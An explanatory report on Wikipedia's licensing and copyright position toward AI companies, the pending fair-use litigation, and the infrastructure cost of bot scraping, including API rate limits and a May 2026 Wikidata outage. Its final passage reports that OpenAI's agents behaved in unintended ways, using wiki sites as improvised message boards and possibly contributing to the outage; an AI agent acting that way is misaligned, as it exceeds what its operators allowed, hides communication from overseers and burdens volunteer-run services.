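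Wikimedia Enterprise therefore charges only for delivery, and tells customers that they need no additional contract for data licensing. In March 2024, a member of its team emailed mjbommar, a developer who had asked for permission to train a model on Wikipedia. She wrote that customers receive a royalty-free licence to use the APIs, but that the content remains under its free licences. The developer published the email in *Clarification regarding Wiki content*.

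Unlike Wikipedia, a newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so it can refuse an AI company permission to use that work, charge for it, or sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Atlantic made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Under that deal, ChatGPT should link to the magazine's site when it cites the magazine's articles, according to Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*.

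The discussion site Reddit is a closer comparison, since its users also write the content. In February 2024 Google gained access to Reddit's data and the ability to "train on" it, as TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* notes. Reddit can include such permission in a contract because its users grant the company a broad licence that it can pass on, rather than licensing their work to everyone as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

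Wikipedia's content is already free, which weakens the Foundation's bargaining position. When the Foundation launched its paid service in 2021, its negotiators had very little leverage over companies such as Google. Lane Becker and Liam Wyatt of the Enterprise team discussed this problem at an event described in Open Future's *Wikimedia Enterprise* (2021). The article predicted that the contracts would be a "strange hybrid" of a commercial deal and corporate social responsibility.

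### What the licence requires

Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use, so a company can sell a printed Wikipedia or build a chatbot on it. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *License information*, a guide for people who download its database dumps, anyone may copy, change and use the content of Wikimedia projects for any purpose, forever.

Some contributors are surprised that Wikipedia's licences allow commercial use. Mitchell (2023), in *Wikimedia Terms of Use*, finds it understandable that people who write for a charity's website expect mostly noncommercial use of their work. The Foundation explicitly warns them otherwise in its terms. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis object that contributors cannot allow use for the public good while refusing corporate use. They call mass AI scraping "legally fine, but not ethically". "Legally fine" is too simple, since a company that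 relies on the licence still has to meet its conditions.

One condition of the licence is that reusers identify the source and the licence and indicate any changes. They can do this in any way that is reasonable for the medium. A link to the article is often enough, because the article's page names the licence and lists everyone who has edited it. Wikimedia Enterprise makes this easier by including the licence's name and a link to the licence with each page, according to its help pages.

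The other condition, share-alike, applies to anyone who publishes an adaptation. Suppose a company translates the article on Leo XIV into Welsh and sells the translation in an app. It may charge whatever it likes, but it has to license the translation under the same terms, so a customer may copy it and give it away.

Share-alike is much harder for a chatbot company to comply with than the credit requirement. An answer that closely rewrites a Wikipedia article may be an adaptation, in which case the company would have to let everyone reuse that answer under CC BY-SA. If the answer also borrows heavily from a newspaper article, the company may have no right to license the combined text that way. It's possible, but a stretch, to argue that a model trained on Wikipedia is itself an adaptation, since the model consists of billions of numbers.

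Some material on Wikipedia has other terms. Photographs have their own authors and licences, and a company that copies a picture has to credit its photographer. A small amount of content, such as some quotations and images, is not under an open licence. Wikipedia's editors include it because they believe that fair use or another exception permits it.

### When the conditions fall away

The licence grants permission, and its conditions bind only people who need that permission. Under one of its clauses, the terms do not apply where an exception to copyright covers the use. For example, copyright law normally allows a critic to quote two sentences from a Wikipedia article to point out a mistake, so the critic could leave out the credit without breaking the licence.

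In the United States, the most important exception to copyright is fair use. Judges decide it case by case by weighing four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists as the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Other countries have narrower, more specific exceptions. EU law, for instance, lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved that right.

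The case for training on Wikipedia without paying looks fairly strong under the American fair use test. The purpose of the training favours the company if a judge finds it "transformative", meaning that it puts the text to a new use, although the company's commercial motive may count against it. Wikipedia's articles are published and factual, which helps the company, but copying them whole weakens its case. On the market factor, AI companies cannot take sales from the volunteers, who give the text away. They may draw readers away from Wikipedia, though, and a judge would have to decide whether the law counts that as market harm.

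Even if training on Wikipedia is fair use, a company has a much weaker case for needing no permission when its chatbot reproduces articles word for word. Models can memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data, and many websites carry copies of Wikipedia articles. If a chatbot printed four paragraphs of the article on Leo XIV, the company would be giving a user the volunteers' own prose. It could comply with the licence by giving credit, but a model answering from its parameters has no record of where the paragraphs came from.

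Retrieval can involve copying twice, first when the service puts passages from the current article into the prompt and again if the answer reuses their wording. The answer is also more likely to replace a visit to the article, since it covers the same subject and is equally up to date. But the service can easily credit the source because it has the page's address.

Copyright does not protect bare facts. A chatbot that gives the pope's birthday as 14 September 1955 does not have to credit Wikipedia's volunteers, even if the date came from their article, because it has copied none of their expression. A five-paragraph account of his election that follows the article's structure and phrasing may copy a good deal of their expression.

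Wikidata's contributors go further and waive their rights in the data under a dedication called CC0, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. A company can copy the whole database and sell it without mentioning Wikidata. A voice assistant that takes the pope's birthday from Wikidata therefore doesn't have to credit anyone.

### The Foundation's brief of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, in which an outsider offers a judge an argument. The case, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, combines more than a dozen lawsuits by authors and news organisations, including the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

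The Foundation filed "in support of neither party". It agreed with the AI companies that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but agreed with the publishers that fair use probably does not cover fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. The fullest account is *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026).

The Foundation supported training partly because it benefits from language models, which help it find personal information that people have posted illegally on its sites and help volunteers with edits. Its lawyers wrote that treating developing such models as "categorically not fair use" would defeat the purposes of copyright. They also objected to letting copyright owners "gatekeep all uses of copied works under proprietary terms", as Wright quotes them.

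On retrieval, the Foundation was concerned about the link between authors and their readers. If a chatbot may reproduce a page and ignore its licence, Wikipedia would lose credit and people would have less reason to publish openly. Wikipedia has a stake in whether newspapers can charge for their text, even though its own is free, because its volunteers need newspapers, books and journals to cite. The Foundation warned that unlimited fair use could produce a "more closed web" with fewer of these sources, according to The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*.

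In the third part of its argument, according to Rijo, the Foundation told the court that scraping a page is not in itself a "use" under copyright law. A judge who agreed would presumably consider only what a company does with its copy, while the publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring the copies in the first place. This part is more surprising because the Foundation has spent years complaining about scrapers, but its complaint is mainly about the load on its servers, which copyright law was never designed to limit.

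The Foundation gave the court three reasons why Stein should read the brief. It said that it could explain how a ruling would affect projects built on Creative Commons licences, that it had long made machine-learning tools, and that neither side had explored in depth how retrieval affects "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". Rijo considers the last claim debatable.

Stein approved the brief and 55 others for filing on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The approval means only that he may consider the brief. He had not ruled on fair use by mid-November.

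The Foundation distinguishes between training and retrieval, but training alone may also cause the harm it fears. A model can explain the fall of the Roman Empire from its training alone, and the person who asked may never open the Wikipedia article. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) uses Wikipedia to make roughly this point against a broad view of fair use. It argues that judges should also consider what society loses when AI weakens the sources it learned from. The Foundation shares this worry, but it evidently thinks restricting training would do more harm than good.

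Even if the Foundation won completely, no one would have to pay. A chatbot could still retrieve Wikipedia's articles for free if it credited Wikipedia and met the share-alike condition. A complete defeat would do less damage than Wright suggests. Wright writes that it could end Wikipedia's licence-based model, but the licence would still bind, for example, a company that republished the encyclopedia under its own name, since fair use would be very unlikely to cover that.

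### Publishers and AI companies

The publishers' main argument is that AI companies could buy permission but choose not to. In *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Albanese (2026) reports that several publishing groups told Stein fair use should not excuse copying where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The plaintiffs add that OpenAI took some works from pirate sites and that its models' output can also infringe copyright.

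Publishers have made the same argument elsewhere. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other groups asked to file a brief in a California case over the Mosaic language models. The association said such models use expressive works to generate substitutes for those works, and so take over markets that belong to the copyright owners, including the market for AI licences.

The argument about lost licence fees does not fit Wikipedia well, because its contributors have already licensed their text for free. A company that wanted different terms, such as permission to adapt an article without share-alike, would have to find and persuade everyone who still held copyright in the text.

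OpenAI argues that training and using its models is fair use because these are "transformative, non-expressive analytical uses" that do not replace the originals. On this view, a model learns patterns from the text, and copyright does not cover patterns. OpenAI also denies that its outputs infringe, so it disagrees with the Foundation about retrieval, though both think training is lawful.

The US government sided with OpenAI on training in September 2026. This appears to be its first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training, and a judge need not follow its advice, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The US government (2026) argued that misapplying fair use to language models would hold back creative and scientific progress. It also urged courts to judge internal training separately from what a model shows the public,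 as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains. Stein could therefore accept these arguments and still adopt the Foundation's view of retrieval.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls training "highly transformative" and says that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Elsewhere, Sag accepts that there is a market for access to some concentrated collections, such as Reddit's, but expects none for the trillions of tokens that the best models need. Under the brief's argument, publishers could still win on other grounds, including some indirect forms of substitution and a company's failure to get lawful access to a work.

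By the 30 October deadline, the court had received 52 outside briefs. Albanese counts 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the AI companies and eight neutral. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

### What US courts have decided

Trial judges have disagreed. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training AI on books was fair use. OpenAI cites both rulings as confirmation of its position, but both had important limits.

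In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Evidence of market harm could therefore matter greatly in the New York case, but in October 2026 Stein struck out some of the plaintiffs' evidence, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had objected that the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies any conflict, Albanese reports, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's motion.

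In a third ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected the defence of Ross, an AI start-up that had used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. Ross's tool did not generate text as a chatbot does, so the case is only loosely comparable to those about chatbots. It was before a federal appeals court in December 2025, according to LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025).

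None of these decisions binds Stein, and other cases were moving forward in 2026. The court in the Mosaic case scheduled a hearing on fair use for 30 October. In California, publishers' and authors' groups backed music companies that accuse Anthropic of training on their song lyrics, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). All of these plaintiffs want to control or charge for their work, whereas a suit over Wikipedia would come from authors who wanted only credit and share-alike.

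### Credit in practice

The Foundation asks AI companies for credit whether or not the law requires it. Wikimedia's Attribution Framework, a set of recommendations for reusers, has a section on AI assistants that lists the source, the title and a link as essential. A chatbot that followed it when answering a question about the pope would name Wikipedia and give the article's title and a link. It could also show the number of references or the date of the last update, and invite the user to edit or donate.

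Credit matters for practical as well as moral reasons. Techdirt quotes the Foundation's explanation that credit sustains a "virtuous cycle" in which people visit the source and some of them contribute. The Enterprise email that mjbommar published similarly describes how a reader follows a link, learns that anyone can edit, and becomes a volunteer.

A chatbot that retrieves an article can meet this request by placing a link next to the sentence the article supports. This does not work for training, because no particular article leads to a particular answer. According to the email to the developer, a general notice to customers would probably not meet the licence's requirements, partly because it would have to reach everyone who received the content. A list of training data in a technical report, like the one for Olmo 3, gives Wikipedia some credit, but few chatbot users will read it.

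The Enterprise contracts could require credit that copyright law does not, but it is unclear whether they do. If Microsoft had promised such credit, winning on fair use would not normally release it from that promise. The contracts remain secret, and the 2024 email indicates only that the content stays under its existing licences, which could leave a customer free to rely on fair use. According to Open Future, the Enterprise team also said in 2021 that it was hard to enforce any additional standards.

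Wikimedia Enterprise says at least one customer, the search engine Ecosia, credits and links to Wikipedia when it shows Wikipedia's facts in panels beside its search results. However, Wikimedia Enterprise is a seller describing a satisfied client, and search engines normally link to their sources.

Chatbots credit Wikipedia often but unevenly. Wikipedia was the most cited website in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of four services, three of which belong to companies on Enterprise's list of customers. But some answers had no citations, and a citation does not fulfil the share-alike condition where that applies. According to the Enterprise email, many companies developing language models "may not be compliant" with the letter or the spirit of the licences. Its author worked for a business that offers help with compliance, and she named no company. Wikimedia engineers also list lack of attribution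 among the problems they see with crawlers.

If a company broke the licence, the Foundation would struggle to enforce it in court. Under US law, only the owner of a copyright, or someone with an exclusive licence, can sue for infringement. For most Wikipedia articles, the owners are the volunteers who wrote them. They would have to prove which sentences they wrote and pay for a lawyer, and they might win little money.

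## What does automated copying cost Wikipedia?

The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the servers, connections and staff that deliver Wikipedia's text to companies that copy it for free. Bots cost more to serve than people because they request pages that hardly anyone else opens. In April 2025 the Foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. It did not say how much of this traffic was for AI. Some Wikipedia editors think gaps in the Foundation's free downloads are partly to blame for the bot traffic.

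### Why a rarely read page costs more

The Foundation keeps its data in two core data centres in the United States. It also runs five smaller caching centres, the newest in São Paulo, which store temporary copies of pages that people nearby have requested. When someone in Rio de Janeiro opens the article on Leo XIV, the caching centre can usually send a stored copy at once. Foundation engineer Effie Mouzeli says in her talk *Running Wikipedia on bare metal* (2026) that more than 90% of requests go no further than a caching centre.

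An article about an obscure moth takes more work to serve. If nobody nearby has opened it recently, the caching centre has no copy and passes the request to a core data centre. There MediaWiki looks for the parts of the page in fast memory, gets anything missing from a database, and assembles them. The caching centre then keeps a copy for the next visitor. Engineers call this a cache miss. It is what the Foundation's staff mean by expensive traffic, according to notes from a session they held for developers in May 2025 (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025)).

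Caching works well for people because they mostly read the same things. As a rule of thumb, Mouzeli says, a fifth of a site's content attracts four-fifths of its traffic. A crawler that reads every page once therefore sends four-fifths of its requests to pages that people seldom open. Few readers will want those pages in the same week, so the copies left in the cache are of little use.

Those copies can also slow the site for readers. A cache has limited room, and many caches make space by discarding whatever has gone longest without a request. A crawler working through a million obscure articles can push out popular ones, which the next reader must then wait for. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, compared one of its servers with and without AI crawlers. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* (Wildani and Ahmad) reports that the crawlers clearly reduced the share of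 requests the cache could serve, though the effect was still "relatively limited". Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, but its evidence does come from outside the Foundation. The academic paper behind it, *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), describes the same pattern of varied requests with little reuse.

Staff at the May 2025 session thought that caching everything, an obvious remedy, would probably cost too much, though they had not worked out the price. The articles' source text takes up only about 500 gigabytes, but the finished pages are larger, and each exists in several versions, such as mobile and desktop. Images and videos take up far more space than text. Every edit also makes the stored copies out of date.

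Wildani and Ahmad prefer to give AI traffic a separate cache or to change the rule for what a cache discards. In their first experiments, a different rule seemed able to serve people equally well with or without the crawlers. That would help readers, but crawler requests for uncached pages would still add work for the core data centres.

### The April 2025 measurements

Three Wikimedia Foundation staff, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, reported in a post of 1 April 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs scraping images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the free media library where Wikipedia gets its pictures. Commons then held 144 million files.

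This figure covers only images, video and other media. Later accounts often leave that out, including slides Wikimedia staff showed to internet engineers in July 2025, and so make it sound as if all of the Foundation's traffic had risen by half.

While moving some systems, the team noticed that only a fraction of the requests that were expensive to serve behaved like a web browser. A browser downloads a page and runs its JavaScript, the small programs that make menus and buttons work, while a simple scraper saves the page's code without running it. On closer inspection, the team found that bots accounted for at least 65% of the expensive requests, compared with about 35% of all page views.

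Those shares give a rough comparison between a bot and a person. Take 100 page views, and divide the expensive traffic that goes with them into 100 equal units. The bots' 35 views account for 65 units, or about 1.86 units each. The people's 65 views account for the other 35 units, or about 0.54 each. The ratio is

(65 / 35) ÷ (35 / 65) ≈ 3.4,

so an average bot view accounts for about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as an average human view. By the same figures, bots nearly triple the expensive traffic, since people alone would produce only 35 of the 100 units.

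Both shares are uncertain. A scraper that runs a full browser passes the JavaScript test, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum. The 35% may also be too low. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, bots designed to look like people inflated the count of human readers in May and June 2025, and the Foundation recognised many of them only after it updated its detection system. If bots made half of all page views and still caused 65% of the expensive traffic, the ratio would fall to about 1.9. The ratio also excludes the cost of delivering cached pages, so it doesn't compare total costs.

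The figures also don't show a trend. The July slides and the Wikimedia Foundation's page about its 2025–26 plans on the MediaWiki site both repeat 35% and 65%, apparently from the same measurement. But the Foundation reports "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its 2026–27 annual plan.

### Jimmy Carter's debate video

When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day. The Foundation could handle those views, but many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic rose to twice its normal rate. A few of the Foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Engineers fixed the problem by rerouting traffic.

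People caused this surge, but bots had already used up some of the spare capacity. For example, a connection that can carry 100 units of traffic and normally carries 40 can absorb a surge of 50, but not if scraping has raised its normal load to 60. Mueller and colleagues did not publish the capacity of the connections that filled up, so nobody outside the Foundation can check whether those connections could have carried the surge without the scrapers' traffic.

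The site handled a much larger surge five months later, when the cardinals elected Leo XIV. Requests peaked at 800,000 a second, about six times the usual rate, according to Mouzeli. Editors kept changing his article, and each change made the cached copies out of date. Bandwidth only doubled, probably because most people wanted an article rather than a long video. The Carter episode therefore shows that some connections had little spare capacity, but not that the whole network was close to failing.

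### Engineers' time and wasted requests

In an earlier talk, *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (2025), Mouzeli lists the costs as traffic, computing, electricity, and engineers' time and fatigue. The Foundation has about 40 site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. They have to find and block the heaviest crawlers before readers notice a problem. Staff at the May 2025 session compared this work to "playing whac-a-mole".

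Blocking has become harder because some scrapers use residential proxies, which route their requests through the home connections of ordinary people who may not know it. Mouzeli gives the example of someone who thinks they have only downloaded a solitaire game. These requests look to the Foundation like requests from readers, so blocking an address may shut out a real reader. The Foundation's engineers were still fighting these scrapers in 2026, as a talk at that year's developer meeting shows (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026)).

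Crawlers also visit sites that contain no encyclopedia articles, including the Foundation's bug tracker, its code review site and test versions of its wikis. Volunteers and staff use these sites to fix the software. The sites have few readers, so a cache probably holds few of the pages crawlers request.

Some of the traffic does not benefit the companies. Wildani and Ahmad found that a substantial share of requests from popular AI crawlers led to errors or redirects. According to Wikimedia's July slides, several teams in one large company may also copy the same data without knowing about each other.

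AI search tools can be wasteful too. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked several of them about pages on test sites and recorded every request the sites received. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools typically requested a page once per question, while xAI's requested it six times. When a page did not exist or was off limits, xAI's tool still sent 4 to 14 requests. But all three companies reused pages they had fetched for one user to answer another user's question, which saves the site some work. The tests did not involve Wikipedia.

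### Would better downloads help?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) responded to the Foundation's figures by writing that there was "no excuse for crawling Wikipedia", given its bulk downloads. That is a fair criticism of companies that want text, but there is no bulk download for pictures.

When The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, republished the post by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor called HaeB agreed in a comment that badly behaved scrapers were a problem, but objected that the Foundation had offered no public dump of Commons media for over a decade. The growth the Foundation complained of was in this same material. Enterprise, the paid service, did not appear to sell the files either, which HaeB thought might explain why the post never mentioned it.

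This gap has existed for years. An outside host published sets of Commons images between April and December 2012, then had hardware trouble, according to a report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's bug tracker. The Foundation has backed up the files regularly since 2021, but the public cannot use the backups, according to a separate Phabricator request. HaeB also described a plan by the Foundation's researchers to release image datasets for AI developers, which the Foundation put off in 2024.

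People with no connection to AI companies have had to scrape as a result. Wikimedia Finland, an association of Wikipedia supporters, once downloaded all of Commons to look for duplicate photographs. One of its members told the May 2025 session that repeating the job would mean another three-month project to copy a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. In April 2025, the Foundation introduced rules asking bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying a petabyte would take about ten years.

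HaeB also worried about the "right to fork", the freedom to copy a whole wiki and run it elsewhere if the Foundation goes astray. If the Foundation restricts mass downloading and offers no dump, people can't exercise that freedom in practice.

Two of the Foundation's staff replied. Jonathan Tweed, a product manager, wrote that they were looking for responsible ways to provide the images, possibly including new dumps, and never intended to block all downloading. Birgit Mueller, one of the post's three authors, doubted that a dump would change how companies behave. She argued that they scrape the whole web and probably prefer one tool that works everywhere to a special method for Wikimedia. Crawlers were already taking material available in dumps or through Enterprise. At the session in May, staff said that text dumps had not stopped the bots, so image dumps would not either. They also mentioned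 technical and possibly legal obstacles.

Mueller's reply is convincing for text, where many companies ignore the dumps that the Foundation offers. It is weaker for images, because the Foundation offers no image dump. The Foundation can count the crawlers that ignore its text dumps, but not the requests that the dumps prevent. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, used a dump. Some image scrapers might also use one, but nobody will know how many until the Foundation offers it.

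### Whose bots are they?

Bot traffic is not necessarily related to AI. Automated programs account for 32% of traffic on Cloudflare's network, close to their 35% share of Wikipedia's page views. That traffic on Cloudflare includes search engine crawlers, advertising networks and programs that check whether a site is working. The JavaScript test suggests what kind of software sent a request, but not the purpose of the request. Mueller and colleagues wrote that the scrapers were collecting training data for language models "and other use cases", but did not give a share for either.

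In the post, they blamed AI for the 50% increase in multimedia traffic, but a month later a group at the May 2025 session noted that user studies were still needed to understand the increase.

A crawler's name does little to identify it, because any program can call itself "AppleBot". Chen and colleagues found that xAI's search tool identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sent requests from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests they checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. A website could easily count the rest as human readers.

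The figures also do not separate training from retrieval, and the balance between the two has probably shifted since the Foundation's post. Chen and colleagues report that requests AI assistants made to answer users' questions grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, and most of that year came after the post.

The post did not name any company, so readers cannot tell from it whether Amazon, Meta or any other Enterprise customer was responsible. But in October 2026, according to Novaknown, the Foundation said that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to an outage that May in which half of outside queries to Wikidata timed out.

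The post named no companies, but it still strengthened the Foundation's position with large ones. More than 200 media outlets covered it, and the Foundation then updated its bot rules, most of which dated from 2009. When asked at the May session whether talks with the big commercial operators had changed since, staff said the post had given them something to point to and had changed "at least 2 or 3 conversations".

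## Did the deals end unpaid scraping?

The deals did not end unpaid scraping. On 2 March 2026, less than seven weeks after naming its new customers, the Wikimedia Foundation told developers that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load" on its servers. That spring it limited how much anonymous programs could request from its APIs, but in July it could stop only about 30% of abusive requests. In May, scrapers disrupted Wikidata's public query service for several days, and the Foundation later said that agents operated by OpenAI may have contributed.

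### What a contract changes

An Enterprise contract binds only the company that signs it. The Foundation had named eleven customers by January 2026, and anyone else could still run a crawler. Those customers could also still get data for free through the dumps, the public APIs and Enterprise's free accounts.

The contracts are secret, so it is unclear whether any customer promised to stop scraping. According to an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, the paid service is faster than scraping and can deliver more data. That gives customers a reason to stop scraping even if their contracts don't require it.

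A customer may also keep scraping Wikipedia after buying the data. A company that crawls the whole web would have to set its crawler to skip Wikipedia, and the team that runs the crawler may not know that another team has bought the data. Amazon and Microsoft also rent out servers, and their contracts with Wikimedia Enterprise would not normally cover scraping by the renters.

It is also unclear whether Enterprise supplies image files. The DeepLearning.AI article lists Wikimedia Commons images among the data that Enterprise offers, but the Wikipedia editor HaeB saw no sign in April 2025 that Enterprise sold the files. If customers get only the images' addresses and descriptions, they still have to download the pictures from the Foundation's ordinary servers.

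The contracts may still have reduced scraping. A company that receives a fresh copy of the encyclopedia every day has little reason to request the same articles one by one. But neither the April 2025 measurements by Mueller and colleagues nor the March 2026 announcement separates customers' traffic from everyone else's, so outsiders cannot check whether customers scrape less.

The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) was still reporting a steep rise in bot traffic on 27 April, in its draft plan for the coming year, and called the changes in its traffic "a structural shift" rather than a temporary phenomenon. The contracts could have reduced scraping even so, because growth in other bots' requests can hide the reduction. If Enterprise's customers used to send 20 of every 100 bot requests and then stopped, and everyone else's requests grew by a quarter, from 80 to 100, the total would still be 100.

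Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) says that the Foundation launched its paid service because constant requests from bots were a structural problem. Reducing the load on its servers may have been one of the aims, but the Foundation launched the service before the recent surge in scraping.

How much the contracts could achieve depends on who does the scraping. In December 2025 The Signpost (2025) pointed out that neither Jimmy Wales nor the Foundation had made clear how much of the load came from large companies and how much from smaller start-ups or "rogue players". OpenAI says GPTBot, its crawler for training data, obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not visit. But Giuseppe Lavagetto, a Foundation engineer, has described an "impersonators problem", so a request in a well-known crawler's name may come from someone else.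 If operators who hide their identity cause most of the load, even contracts with every large AI company would leave most of it in place.

### The limits of spring 2026

Before 2026, the Foundation's engineers found and blocked many heavy crawlers one at a time. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced a more general system, to be introduced over the following month. It sorts programs by how well the Foundation knows them and sets the lowest limits for those it knows nothing about.

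The first step is to identify the programs that send requests. About 33% of the requests to the Foundation's APIs came from programs that did not identify themselves. A program can identify itself by logging in to a Wikimedia account or through its user agent, a line of text sent with every request that might give the tool's name and a contact address for its developer. If a program malfunctions and sends a thousand requests a second, an engineer who knows the developer can ask for a fix. Otherwise, the engineer can only slow the program down or block it.

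The second step was a low limit on anonymous requests, planned for early March. It also covered API requests from web browsers, which can come from small add-ons that change how a Wikipedia page works. Higher limits for identified programs were due in early April. The limits apply across all the Foundation's projects, so a program that uses Wikipedia, Wikidata and Commons has one allowance for all three.

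| Who sends the API request | Treatment under the March 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| Anonymous program outside the Foundation's own hosting | Low limit from early March |
| Web browser, without a login | Low limit from early March |
| Program that identifies itself or logs in | Higher limit from early April |
| Bot that volunteers have approved on any wiki | No new limit |
| Tool on the Foundation's hosting for volunteers | Exempt for now |
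| Program that the Foundation knows well | No new limit |

The exemptions protect the software that volunteers depend on. Bots that undo vandalism may have to check edits very quickly, and a limit designed for an AI company could stop them during an attack. A bot approved on one wiki is exempt on all of them if it logs in. Many smaller tools run on Toolforge, the Foundation's hosting service for volunteers' programs, and keep their access without logging in.

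Researchers have no special exemption. A historian who wants the birthplaces of 50,000 painters can identify the program they use and work within the higher limit, or ask the Foundation for more. A data dump may be easier for a project like this.

The announcement described the limits as "low" and "higher" without giving numbers, but it linked to a page with more detail. The Foundation wrote that it had set the limits as high as possible to spare its volunteers.

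These limits cover only API requests, so the Foundation needs other controls, including blocks, for crawlers that download ordinary web pages. To block a scraper, engineers search records of recent requests to find features that the scraper's requests share. They then write a rule that rejects matching requests at the edge of the network, before they reach the core data centres. The rule can miss some of the scraper's traffic if it is too narrow, or shut out readers if it is too broad.

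### Thirty per cent of what?

In July 2026, the New York Times article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reported that the Foundation could halt only "about 30% of abusive data requests", and added "about 1.5 billion daily". The wording leaves it unclear whether 1.5 billion refers to all abusive requests or only those the Foundation stops.

If the Foundation stops 1.5 billion abusive requests a day and that is 30% of them, the total is 5 billion and 3.5 billion get through. If 1.5 billion is the total number of abusive requests, the Foundation stops 450 million and 1.05 billion get through, which is still about 12,000 a second.

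The Foundation's overall traffic gives a rough way to compare the two readings. The peak of 800,000 requests a second after Leo XIV's election was about six times the usual rate, which was therefore about 133,000 a second, or

133,000 × 86,400 ≈ 11.5 billion a day.

Against that total, 1.5 billion abusive requests would be about 13% of all traffic, and 5 billion would be about 43%. The higher share looks doubtful because all bots, including welcome ones, accounted for only about 35% of page views in the 2025 measurements. But page views and requests are different units, and bot traffic had grown by July 2026. The wording of the sentence slightly favours the reading in which the Foundation stops 1.5 billion requests, while the arithmetic slightly favours the other reading. It is therefore unclear whether the number is a count of blocked requests.

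The 30% figure may be too high, because the Foundation can only count the abuse it recognises. heise online reported that in 2025 the Foundation counted many disguised bots as readers until it updated its detection system. If similar bots went undetected in 2026, the Foundation was stopping less than 30% of the actual abuse.

The article also says that scraping accounts for "nearly a third" of the Foundation's most intensive bandwidth demands. In April 2025, the Foundation said bots accounted for at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. A fall by half in little over a year would be a major improvement, and hard to reconcile with the draft plan's warning about bot traffic. The two figures probably measure different things, or the newspaper may have meant nearly two thirds.

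The figures date from early July, about three months after the last API limit was due to take effect. No newer figures appear to be public.

### The Wikidata outage

The Wikidata Query Service is a free tool that answers questions by combining facts from Wikidata. Someone can ask it for every living composer born in a town of fewer than 5,000 people, for example. Working out the answer can take far more computing than sending a stored copy of an article, so a fairly small number of difficult queries can overload the service.

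On Thursday 7 May 2026, scrapers began sending large numbers of queries to a Wikimedia database. The Wikimedia Foundation engineers' log, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), describes two problems that followed at one of the two core data centres. First, the database became so busy that many users' queries timed out.

The service's own throttle caused the second problem. It turns away some requests when the database is overloaded, and it also turned away the program that copies volunteers' latest edits into the database, so query results fell further behind Wikidata itself. The delay then triggered another safeguard, which slowed requests to the main Wikidata site. According to Novaknown, six servers were giving out data more than 20 hours old, so a volunteer's correction could have been missing from query results for most of a day.

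The engineers temporarily took the affected servers out of use to let them catch up, and on Friday they limited the heaviest users. But the trouble lasted through the weekend because they had based the limits on a sample of web traffic that missed one scraper. On Monday they found the scraper in the query service's full records and wrote a rule against it, and the rate of failed queries returned to normal. They also prepared a change to stop the throttle from holding back the service's own updates.

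The log contains no company name. The connection with OpenAI came months later, after the company admitted that some of its agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. In September, OpenAI said its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, Satter reported for Reuters. The Foundation then looked for similar activity on its own sites.

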